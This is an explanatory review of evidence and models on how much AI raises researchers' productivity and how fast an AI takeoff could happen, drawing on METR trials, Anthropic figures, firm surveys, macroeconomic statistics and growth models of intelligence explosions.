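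METR considered several other designs. A shorter, more intensive study with higher pay would keep more people in. If each person worked either entirely with AI or entirely without it, participants would have little reason to hold back particular tasks, but the study would lose more of the people who refuse to give up AI and would be less able to detect effects. The researchers could also give everyone the same task.

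METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a November 2026 pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing AI model) run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Nobody had to work without AI, so people had much less reason to refuse to take part. But the 1.8 figure is the speedup from one model to another, on one task with a clear score. Calculating the uplift over no AI would require multiplying it by the uplift from Opus 4.6 on the same task, which the pilot did not measure.

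Results from late 2026 are mixed. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (October 2026) describes two days of industry developers working on robotics tasks. Those with an AI agent did not complete more tasks, work faster or produce programs that worked better. The agent even did worst on the tasks most like those it had handled well in the researchers' earlier tests. The researchers attribute much of this to the developers' inexperience with agents, and expect productivity to change with training.

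### Speed and value

Because trials are so difficult, researchers often survey people instead. In May 2026, METR published *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, doctoral students and founders. The median respondent reported being 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. For speed, METR asked how much longer respondents' tasks would take without AI. Its questions about value included how many months respondents would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

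The two differ because people change what they work on. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and takes an hour to write a document or make a code change. Before AI, the engineer does four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change, but a document still takes an hour. If the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, they finish four documents and eight code changes.

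There are two ways to compute the uplift. The old day's work, four of each, used to take eight hours and now takes six, so the uplift is 8/6, or about 1.33. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, so the uplift is 12/8, or 1.5. Both correctly measure how much faster AI makes the engineer, but for different sets of tasks.

The gain in value lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a factor of 1.41. The three measures move further apart as AI gets better. If AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one, the uplift is 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks.

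The same ordering holds more generally:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Measuring the speedup on the old tasks gives too low a figure because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that now takes less time. The figure for the new tasks is too high because it includes work that nobody would have done if it still took as long as before. This result assumes, among other things, that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. Developers in the first trial plainly didn't know how much AI helped, so the true figure may sometimes not lie between the two.

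METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it much faster. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that with enough Cadillac tasks, the uplift on new tasks can exceed the uplift in value by any factor. One of the two researchers began using AI to build personal apps in minutes that would once have taken months. But he had built almost none before, which suggests they were never worth much to him.

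In a prototype study, a researcher at METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of seven colleagues' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The researcher called this a soft upper bound and thought the real productivity gain was substantially lower. The figures cover only tasks people chose to use Claude Code for, and people are more likely to choose it where it saves the most time. This selection matters for any estimate that starts from what people do with AI today.

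### How far to trust the survey

Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied to its survey, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. A more serious worry is that people may not know how much AI helps them. The median respondent, looking back to March 2025, estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 at that time. The developers in the first trial believed something very similar at the time, but AI was actually slowing them down.

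The trial covered 16 people doing an unusual kind of work, so we shouldn't subtract the same error from the 2026 answers. But there are other signs that those answers are exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents answered tenfold or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could look up public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

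However, the median respondent would give up 29 percent of salary to keep AI tools for a month, which is consistent with a large benefit. METR treats this as weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and an AI model guessed the salaries. Besides, the employer gets most of the profit when someone gets more done.

### Anthropic's fourfold and eightfold figures

The largest estimates come from staff at Anthropic. The company asked technical staff how much Claude Mythos Preview raised their productivity compared with having no AI, according to the model's April 2026 system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Favaro and Clark describe a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, in which the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, "on the kinds of projects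 they would have been working on regardless".

That last phrase should help exclude Cadillac tasks, if respondents took it into account. Favaro and Clark suspect that many did not think hard about such subtleties, and expect the true figure was somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that "productivity uplift" is ambiguous. A 4x uplift could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, that AI is worth as much as hiring three more people like each current employee, or that AI is worth as much as having everyone do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. A 4x uplift in the last sense would be enormous, and the article estimates, with low confidence, that the actual uplift in that sense is only about 1.55x.

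The two figures may be closer than they look. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the week coding and half on other work, and AI makes coding four times as fast. The same work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of a week, an overall uplift of 1.6. If the researcher was thinking mainly of coding when answering the poll, they could honestly have answered "four times".

The eightfold figure is based on code output rather than anyone's opinion. Favaro and Clark report that the typical Anthropic engineer merged (added to the company's shared codebase) eight times as much finished code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026.

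The eightfold figure compares Anthropic's output with its own past, not with that of people who lack AI now, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed there since 2024. But output was flat for four years and then rose eightfold as AI took over writing the code, so AI was almost certainly the main cause. The value of a line of code is less certain. Favaro and Clark themselves say eightfold almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI can use more code to do the same job. Kwa (2026) reports that, for ten developers in METR's first trial, finished tasks contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much new code when the developers could use AI. Kwa nonetheless infers from the eightfold figure that Anthropic's researchers probably get more than twice as much done.

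Some of the extra code is also for jobs that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That is a large speedup, but Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were probably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

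Using data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that AI agents raised coding productivity but that software output rose by less, because reviews took longer and reviewers sent more code back for changes. Favaro and Clark report that code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic too.

The following table shows the changes in completion time from METR's first two trials as multiples of speed. For example, taking 19 percent longer with AI means working at 0.84 times the speed without it.

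| Source | People | Work | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced developers, early 2025 | Tasks they listed in advance | No AI, by coin toss | 0.84 times the speed |
| METR, second trial | 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | Tasks they would risk doing by hand | No AI, by coin toss | 1.22 times the speed |
| METR, second trial | 47 new developers, from August 2025 | Tasks they would risk doing by hand | No AI, by coin toss | 1.04 times the speed |
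| METR, survey | 349 technical workers, early 2026 | Their whole job | Their guess at work without AI | 1.4 to 2 times the value, 3 times the speed |
| Favaro and Clark, poll | 130 Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Projects they would have had anyway | Their guess at work without AI | About 4 times the output |
| Favaro and Clark, code records | Anthropic engineers, spring 2026 | Code merged per day | Engineers in 2024 | 8 times the code |
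| METR, fixed task | Participants in a pilot, 2026 | Speeding up one script | An older AI model | 1.8 times the speed |

The people, the work and the method change along with the date in the table, so the figures from 0.84 to 8 can't be read as a trend. The closest to a like-for-like comparison comes from the ten developers who took part in both of METR's trials, though they chose different tasks in the second and were paid a third as much. Their results suggest that the slowdown of early 2025 had disappeared within a year.

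For takeoff speed, the people who matter most are researchers at the leading AI companies, but no row in the table reports a randomised comparison of their work with and without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast the company's research and development is moving, not how much each person gains. Estimates for individuals at Anthropic in spring 2026 run from Redwood's 1.55 to the staff's own 4. The lower end seems more plausible for the uplift across all of a researcher's work, because people have overestimated their gains before, but nobody has measured that uplift.

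## What do adoption studies and economic statistics say about takeoff?

If AI lets technical workers produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value, as METR's respondents believed, one might expect some of that gain to appear in company results and national output. So far very little has. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. This is evidence against a fast takeoff only if a fast takeoff would have shown up in such figures by now.

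### What firms report

Three central banks and an Australian university asked executives the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that AI adoption ranged from 59 percent of firms in Australia to 78 percent in the United States. Executives reported an average labour productivity gain of 0.29 percent. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent.

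Part of the explanation is that people in most firms hardly use AI. About 3,000 American employees, surveyed separately, used it for an average of 1.8 hours a week. If AI makes people twice as fast during those hours, it saves them 1.8 hours, or 4.5 percent of a 40-hour week. This raises output only if they spend the saved time on something useful.

Executives may also fail to notice effects. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI helped with their own tasks, and executives are much further from the work. A gain of one or two percent would be easy to miss among a business's usual ups and downs.

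Other surveys also show that adoption is wide but shallow. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms had done little more than buy subscriptions. They also describe a "productivity paradox", which they think probably reflects a delay before the benefits turn into revenue. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

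### Danish workers' pay and hours

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked workers' survey answers about AI chatbots to Danish government records of pay and hours, so they did not have to rely on anyone's impression of the effects. Their late-2024 survey reached 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. They compared how pay changed for users and for similar non-users after ChatGPT came out. If users' pay rose by 8 percent and non-users' pay by 7 percent, the estimated effect would be 1 percent, assuming both groups' pay would otherwise have grown equally.

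The estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The same was true for people who used chatbots daily and for those who reported large benefits. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations had fallen, as it had in the United States, but firms that adopted chatbots did not account for the fall.

The work had changed, though. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots and provided both tools and training, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Of all chatbot users, 85 percent said they put the time they saved into other tasks. Some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for people who moved to a new occupation after taking up chatbots than for other workers, but too few workers did this to change the average.

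The study therefore gives good evidence that chatbots had not changed pay or hours by the end of 2024, but much weaker evidence about output. A worker who saves an hour and fills it with other work has the same pay and hours as before, even if the employer gets more done. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check whether this happened because they had firms' financial results only up to 2022. Their comparison would also miss any effect that users and non-users share, and the data end before AI agents came into wide use at work.

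### Data centres and national output

AI has already affected the American economy through spending on data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that companies imported three quarters of this, and imports do not add to GDP, so about 0.3 percent remains. The estimate is still about 0.3 percent after the model accounts for how interest rates and the rest of the economy respond. Share prices also rose with the boom, and people spend more when their shares are worth more, which brings the total to 0.6 percent.

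These figures leave out any gain from using AI. They would be about the same if companies had built the data centres and never used them, so they are weak evidence of what AI can do.

Furman thinks that AI has begun to raise productivity too, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (Feng, 2026) reports that in July he put AI's total contribution since 2019 at perhaps half a percentage point. Even that is hard to separate from other causes. American labour productivity rose by roughly 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a San Francisco Fed measure that rose by only 0.07 percent after excluding growth from extra labour and capital and from working existing staff and machines harder. Carollo and colleagues add that most of the recent pickup began before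 generative AI had spread.

### Why a fast takeoff might not show up yet

New technology takes time to raise productivity, and it can reduce firms' output at first. Feng reports that Furman sorts firms into three groups. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot, and most have not really started. The rest are less productive for now because they have hired people to experiment with AI and have gained little from it so far. If 10 percent of firms become 10 percent more productive, 30 percent become 2 percent less productive and the others stay the same, average productivity rises by 0.4 percent. We could not tell from that average how much productivity could rise once the other firms learn what the best ones know.

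Delays like this hide a fast takeoff more completely than a slow one. Suppose firms take three years to put a new AI model to full use, so output in late 2026 reflects the AI of late 2023. Output would then begin to respond three years into a ten-year takeoff, but two years after the end of a one-year takeoff.

AI might also improve mainly at tasks that help AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which raise economic output. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. A computer can quickly check the result of optimising an algorithm, which makes it easier to train AI to do it. Many other jobs lack such a check, or lack good data to learn from. AI could therefore surpass people at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at much of the work that makes up GDP.

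In their model, algorithmic efficiency accelerates if its feedback loops have a combined strength above one. Broad capabilities, the ones that matter to the economy, also accelerate only if the sum stays above one after adding a term for how the benefit of better algorithms to those capabilities changes as algorithms improve. If the loops have a strength of 1.2 but each one percent gain in efficiency reduces that benefit by 0.3 percent, the added term is -0.3 and the sum is 0.9. Algorithmic progress then accelerates while growth in broad capabilities slows.

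Cunningham and colleagues call this clean division a strong simplification. Coding and mathematics are also easy to check, and skills from such work may spread to other jobs. But large advances can add almost nothing to output. Carollo and colleagues cite AI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an advance that could not be detected in GDP figures.

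Statistics can even stay flat until just before output takes off. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek discuss machines that can do all human work but cost too much to be worth building. If the machines cost four times as much as the workers they would replace, and wages rise by 2 percent a year, firms will not build them for 70 years, and growth will look normal until then. Once firms start building them, growth will rise sharply because the machines can build more machines. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come at some point "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent". We cannot use their argument to predict when.

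### The argument from weak links

The best reason to take the statistics seriously is historical. Charles Jones, an economist who studies growth, points out that an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, much as it has since 1870. According to a summary on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Jones's explanation in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) is that production depends on its weak links. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up because a rubber seal failed, and better engines would not have saved it. Likewise, if software became free and unlimited, firms would still need land, energy, machines and people to do everything else.

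How far a weak link holds output back depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is below one, the scarce input limits output however plentiful the others become. If an input accounts for a share *s* of costs, then in a standard model an unlimited supply of it multiplies output by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so free software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, or half of all inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent, the same figure the formula gives when σ is 0.2. In the same scenario, output would double if σ were 0.5, quadruple at two thirds, and rise sixteenfold at 0.8. So the conclusion that AI's effect will be modest depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured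 for an economy with unlimited cognitive labour.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) fitted a full growth model with weak links to more than 40 years of data. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the model implies that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey considers the model a reasonable account of past automation but doubts that it describes AI. It has a single stock of ideas that helps with every task, so it can't represent AI that improves AI, or companies that aim their research at the weakest links. It also treats the ease of finding new ideas as fixed, but AI may change that, so Lucas's objection applies to this structural model too. Coey admits that critics have mostly suggested changes without building and fitting a rival model.

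Even if Jones and Tonetti are right about output, takeoff speed would still depend on AI research, which may have its own weak links but doesn't need land or building permits for every experiment. Slow adoption would matter if it left AI companies without the revenue to buy chips. Otherwise, capabilities could grow quickly for years while the economy grows at 2 percent.

How much the statistics should change someone's view of takeoff speed depends on what they expected to see under each scenario. Suppose someone gives even odds to a slow and a fast takeoff, and thinks small effects in 2026 had a 95 percent chance under a slow takeoff and an 85 percent chance under a fast one. After seeing small effects, they should raise the chance of a slow takeoff to 53 percent. If they had given small effects only a 30 percent chance under a fast takeoff, they should raise it to 76 percent. A figure close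 to 85 percent seems more reasonable, because most firms use AI little and take a long time to adopt it.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) is the most developed attempt to find signs of a takeoff in economic statistics. By "singularity" he meant economic growth of more than 20 percent a year. His tests use a model in which firms combine labour with information capital, such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is above one, firms can keep replacing labour with information capital. The economy can produce more of that capital but not more labour, so growth keeps rising. In a simulation with σ at 1.25 and capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

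The model implies that several changes should appear in the data along the way, and Nordhaus looked for them in American statistics. Stanford's tracker, a follow-up to this work, includes three of his tests along with other indicators.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above one) | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to measure |
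| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped: could go either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but over a century away | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped: hard to measure |

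Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and sees "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock. Their ratings are less impressive than they sound, because both were rising long before modern AI. The lab compares recent data with the trend's level in 2010, so an indicator can score well just by continuing to rise as before.

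Real interest rates, which the tracker lists as mild evidence, are more interesting because they could move before output does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. But Furman notes that spending on data centres also pushes rates up, and it would do so whether or not anyone expected a takeoff.

The dates in the 2017 results deserve little weight. Nordhaus found capital's share of income rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, and extended that line until the share reached 80 percent, the level at which growth took off in the simulation. That gave a date of about 2100, though he called such projections primitive. A straight line can greatly overestimate the time remaining if change speeds up, as it would in a singularity. For example, a share might start at 40 percent and rise by 1 point in the first year, then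 by 2, 4, 8 and 16 points in the next four. A straight line drawn after the first year would put 70 percent 29 years away, but the share would pass that level in four.

The tests also measure a different process from the one most takeoff models describe, namely the replacement of labour by information capital throughout the economy. AI that improves its own algorithms inside a few companies could go from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks without changing any of the indicators. If several indicators did jump together, that would be strong evidence that something unusual had begun. The absence of such a jump mostly shows that it has not yet reached the wider economy.

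### Adoption inside AI companies

Adoption at the companies that build AI bears more directly on takeoff, and it has been very fast. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices outside customers pay. Doubling every month would produce a 64-fold rise in six months, so the two measures grew at similar rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that researchers often run several agents at once, and that the agents can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

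These figures show that the slow adoption seen in other firms doesn't apply to AI research. OpenAI's researchers adopted agents within months. To run them, the company had to take computing power from other uses, such as experiments, so its managers presumably thought the agents were a better use of it.

But a 100-fold rise is hard to interpret without the starting point. The share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. If it started at 0.01 percent, it has reached only 1 percent.

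The effect on research also depends on how much each extra unit of use adds. If the elasticity of research output to coding inference is 0.02, a 100-fold increase in inference raises output by about 10 percent. If it is 0.3, output roughly quadruples. Usage figures alone can't distinguish these cases, because people may give agents their most valuable work first and then add jobs that matter less. Newer agents may also use more computing power for the same job. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures. A November follow-up in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) series lists agent use as an input, and code, experiments and a capability score as outputs.

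Another approach is to list the tasks in AI research and ask how many of them AI can do. Anthropic has a catalogue of 378 categories of research task, rated for automation. Epoch AI has published a list of more than 60 tasks, each scored from 0 to 5. Such lists show which kinds of work AI has taken over, and repeating the ratings would show how quickly that changes.

A count of automated categories still doesn't measure speed. Suppose AI takes over half of the 378 categories and does that work instantly. If those categories used to fill a tenth of researchers' time, the same research now takes 90 percent as long, a 1.11-fold speedup. If they filled nine tenths, the speedup is tenfold. Weighting each category by the time people once spent on it would help, but researchers would also change what they work on, as METR's engineer did when code became easier to produce than documents.

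Even a well-weighted share doesn't measure how much work AI can do in each category. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from how much research it produces per unit of computing power. If only the share rises, a lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks. In his model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. A lab could therefore automate nearly every category on its list, and its progress could still slow.

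## How do structural models turn AI progress into a takeoff speed?

Figures on use and automation describe what goes into AI research. To get from them to a takeoff speed, researchers need an equation for how much progress a given amount of research produces. Most adapt one that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and R is research effort. The Greek letters are fixed numbers:

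- δ is a scale factor that depends on the units of A and R;
- λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers can work in parallel. People who work at the same time often duplicate one another's results, so if λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast;
- β, which is above zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces a growth rate about 30 percent lower each time efficiency doubles.

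Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

(dA/dt)/A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If R stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises. A field that relies on human researchers therefore has to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains what changes when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Let C be the computing power that runs the AI researchers. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so R = C × A. The growth rate becomes:

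(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Progress now accelerates if λ is greater than β. In this equation r, the returns to research, equals λ/β, so this is the same condition as the earlier r > 1.

Setting R equal to C × A assumes that the costs of training and running an AI fall together, because algorithmic efficiency concerns the training cost, while the number of AI researchers depends on the running cost. The equation also represents all progress as an increase in the number of equally able researchers. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

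### From r to a number of months

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) = 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the last. The table shows what this means if β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
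| 0.8 | 1.07 times | 11 months | 84 months | Never |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.93 times | 3 months | 45 months | About 90 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 8 days | 20 months | About 20 months |

Ord reads the date at which the equation diverges as a deadline by which something outside the equation must take over.

The time for ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, is closer to what people mean by takeoff speed. When r rises from 0.8 to 1.2, progress goes from slowing down to speeding up, but the thousandfold gain still takes 45 months, down from 84. Halving the first doubling time to three months would halve every duration in the table. Early on, the starting speed matters at least as much as r, but r matters more the longer the process runs.

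AI progress can be very fast even while it is slowing down. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, yet AI software improves about 30-fold in under a year.

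### Ceilings and delays

No algorithm running on a pocket calculator can match a human expert, so r must eventually fall to zero. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models this by subtracting the same amount from r at every doubling until r reaches zero at a ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to one after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

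Nobody knows how efficient AI could ultimately become. Forethought estimates that the first AI able to do all AI research could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient. Training such an AI might take 10^28 operations, whereas a human brain performs perhaps 10^24 in a lifetime of learning, so AI could improve 10,000-fold before it learns as efficiently as people do. The rest of the estimated gain is based on guesses about how far better data and learning methods could surpass the brain.

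Hardware also limits progress, because researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running AI. Adding AI researchers without adding chips leaves fewer experiments for each of them. Researchers also have to train a new AI before it can help with research, whereas the equation assumes that every improvement helps at once. Ord calls the time from one round of improvement to the next the *generation time*, and proves that efficiency cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

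If improvements in the table's r = 2 case arrived only once every six months and the first doubled efficiency, the next three would bring it to 4.8, 15 and 76 times its starting level. Growth would still be faster than exponential, because each improvement would bring a larger percentage gain than the last. But efficiency would still be finite after two years, whereas in the original equation it becomes infinite after about 20 months.

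Labs could shorten the generation time. Forethought's earlier paper points out that a lab could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to train a model in a third of the time with the equivalent of ten times as much computation. The paper concludes that training time would probably delay an acceleration, not prevent one. Ord expects the generation time to reach some minimum. Both can be right, because progress could speed up a great deal before training runs reached that minimum.

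Forethought's later paper combines most of these pieces in a simulation. The simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, and it assumes the number of chips does not grow. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. In nearly 60 percent of the runs, at least three years' worth of AI progress at the recent rate happens within one year, and in nearly 20 percent, at least ten years' worth does.

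Most of this speed comes from the initial jump. Forethought assumes that software had been doubling in quality every three months and accounted for half of AI progress, with more computing power accounting for the rest. Matching three years of overall progress through software alone therefore takes 24 doublings. At eight times the old speed, each doubling takes about 11 days, so all 24 take nine months even if progress never accelerates further. At the median inputs, each doubling at first takes about 97 percent as long as the one before, so the feedback loop contributes far less than the jump. The estimate of the jump relies on small surveys of researchers, thought experiments and a simple model, and Forethought doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

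### When several loops run at once

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which gave even odds to a takeoff of less than three years, includes chip research and rising spending on chips as well as progress in algorithms. It also includes a period in which AI can do some tasks but not others. To do a larger share of tasks, AI needs more *effective compute*, meaning computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Takeoff speed depends on how much more it needs to go from 20 to 100 percent of tasks, and on how fast effective compute grows. If AI needed 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all tasks as to do 20 percent of them, and effective compute kept growing about tenfold a year, as Forethought estimates it has recently, the takeoff would last four years. It would be shorter if AI sped up that growth.

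Money can also create a feedback loop, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data that improve AI further. Suppose each one percent gain in efficiency lets a company run its research on 0.3 percent more chips. Research effort then rises by 1.3 percent instead of one percent, and progress accelerates if r is above 1/1.3, or about 0.77. An r of 0.8, which led to a slowdown on fixed hardware, would now lead to acceleration.

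Such an acceleration would not be self-sustaining in the strict sense, because hardware is growing. It would also be slower than this calculation suggests, because factories and power plants take years to build. This loop depends on broad as well as narrow capabilities, since customers have to find AI worth paying for.

In 2026 Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a theory of growth with any number of linked sectors, such as software, chip design and the rest of the economy. The links form a table with a row and a column for each sector. Each entry gives the percentage by which research raises one sector's technology when technology in that sector or another improves by one percent. Progress accelerates if the table's largest *eigenvalue* is above one. This eigenvalue is the factor by which improvements grow with each round of these effects, once the sectors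 are improving in stable proportions.

| | From a 1% gain in software | From a 1% gain in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in software | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Gain in chips | 0.5% | 0.7% |

In this made-up example, neither sector could keep accelerating alone, because each gets back only 0.7 percent from its own one percent gain. But if both improve by one percent, each also gets 0.5 percent from the other's gain, for a total of 1.2 percent. The largest eigenvalue is therefore 1.2, which is above 1, so together they accelerate. If software helped chip design but better chips did nothing for software, the largest eigenvalue would fall to 0.7, however much software helped, and neither sector could keep accelerating.

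Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this theory, multiply the elasticities along each loop and then add the products. In the basic equation, efficiency affects its own progress directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and through the number of AI researchers, with an elasticity of λ. The sum, 1 − β + λ, is above one exactly when r is above one.

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough calculation of whether today's feedback loops are strong enough to sustain an acceleration on their own. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents came out. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, 9 percent a point would make research about four times as productive, while 15 percent would make it about nine times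 as productive. The 9 percent estimate relies on the uplift that engineers report, so if they exaggerate, the true figure is even lower. But Cunningham and colleagues see evidence that the gain per point has been rising.

### When AI can do only part of the research

The basic equation assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model instead tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do and how much work each chip does on them.

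The tasks left to people act as weak links. Let *a* be the share of tasks that AI can do and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Even with an unlimited supply of AI labour, research output can be at most

(1 / (1 − a))^(1 / (1 − σ))

times what the human staff could produce alone. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, the limit is about 6 times the output of the staff alone, and if it can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370 times. Cheaper AI helps a lab get closer to the limit, but only automating more tasks raises it.

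So the model has two conditions. Each doubling of research effort must more than double both the supply of AI labour and the limit set by human tasks. Tadepalli calls the resulting number of doublings in AI labour the efficiency returns and the number in the limit the capability returns, so both must be above one.

He estimates the efficiency returns by dividing one growth rate by another. Pooling four studies, he finds that the efficiency of AI at a given level of performance grows by 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. The number of research staff at leading labs grows by 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. His estimate of the returns is therefore 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07.

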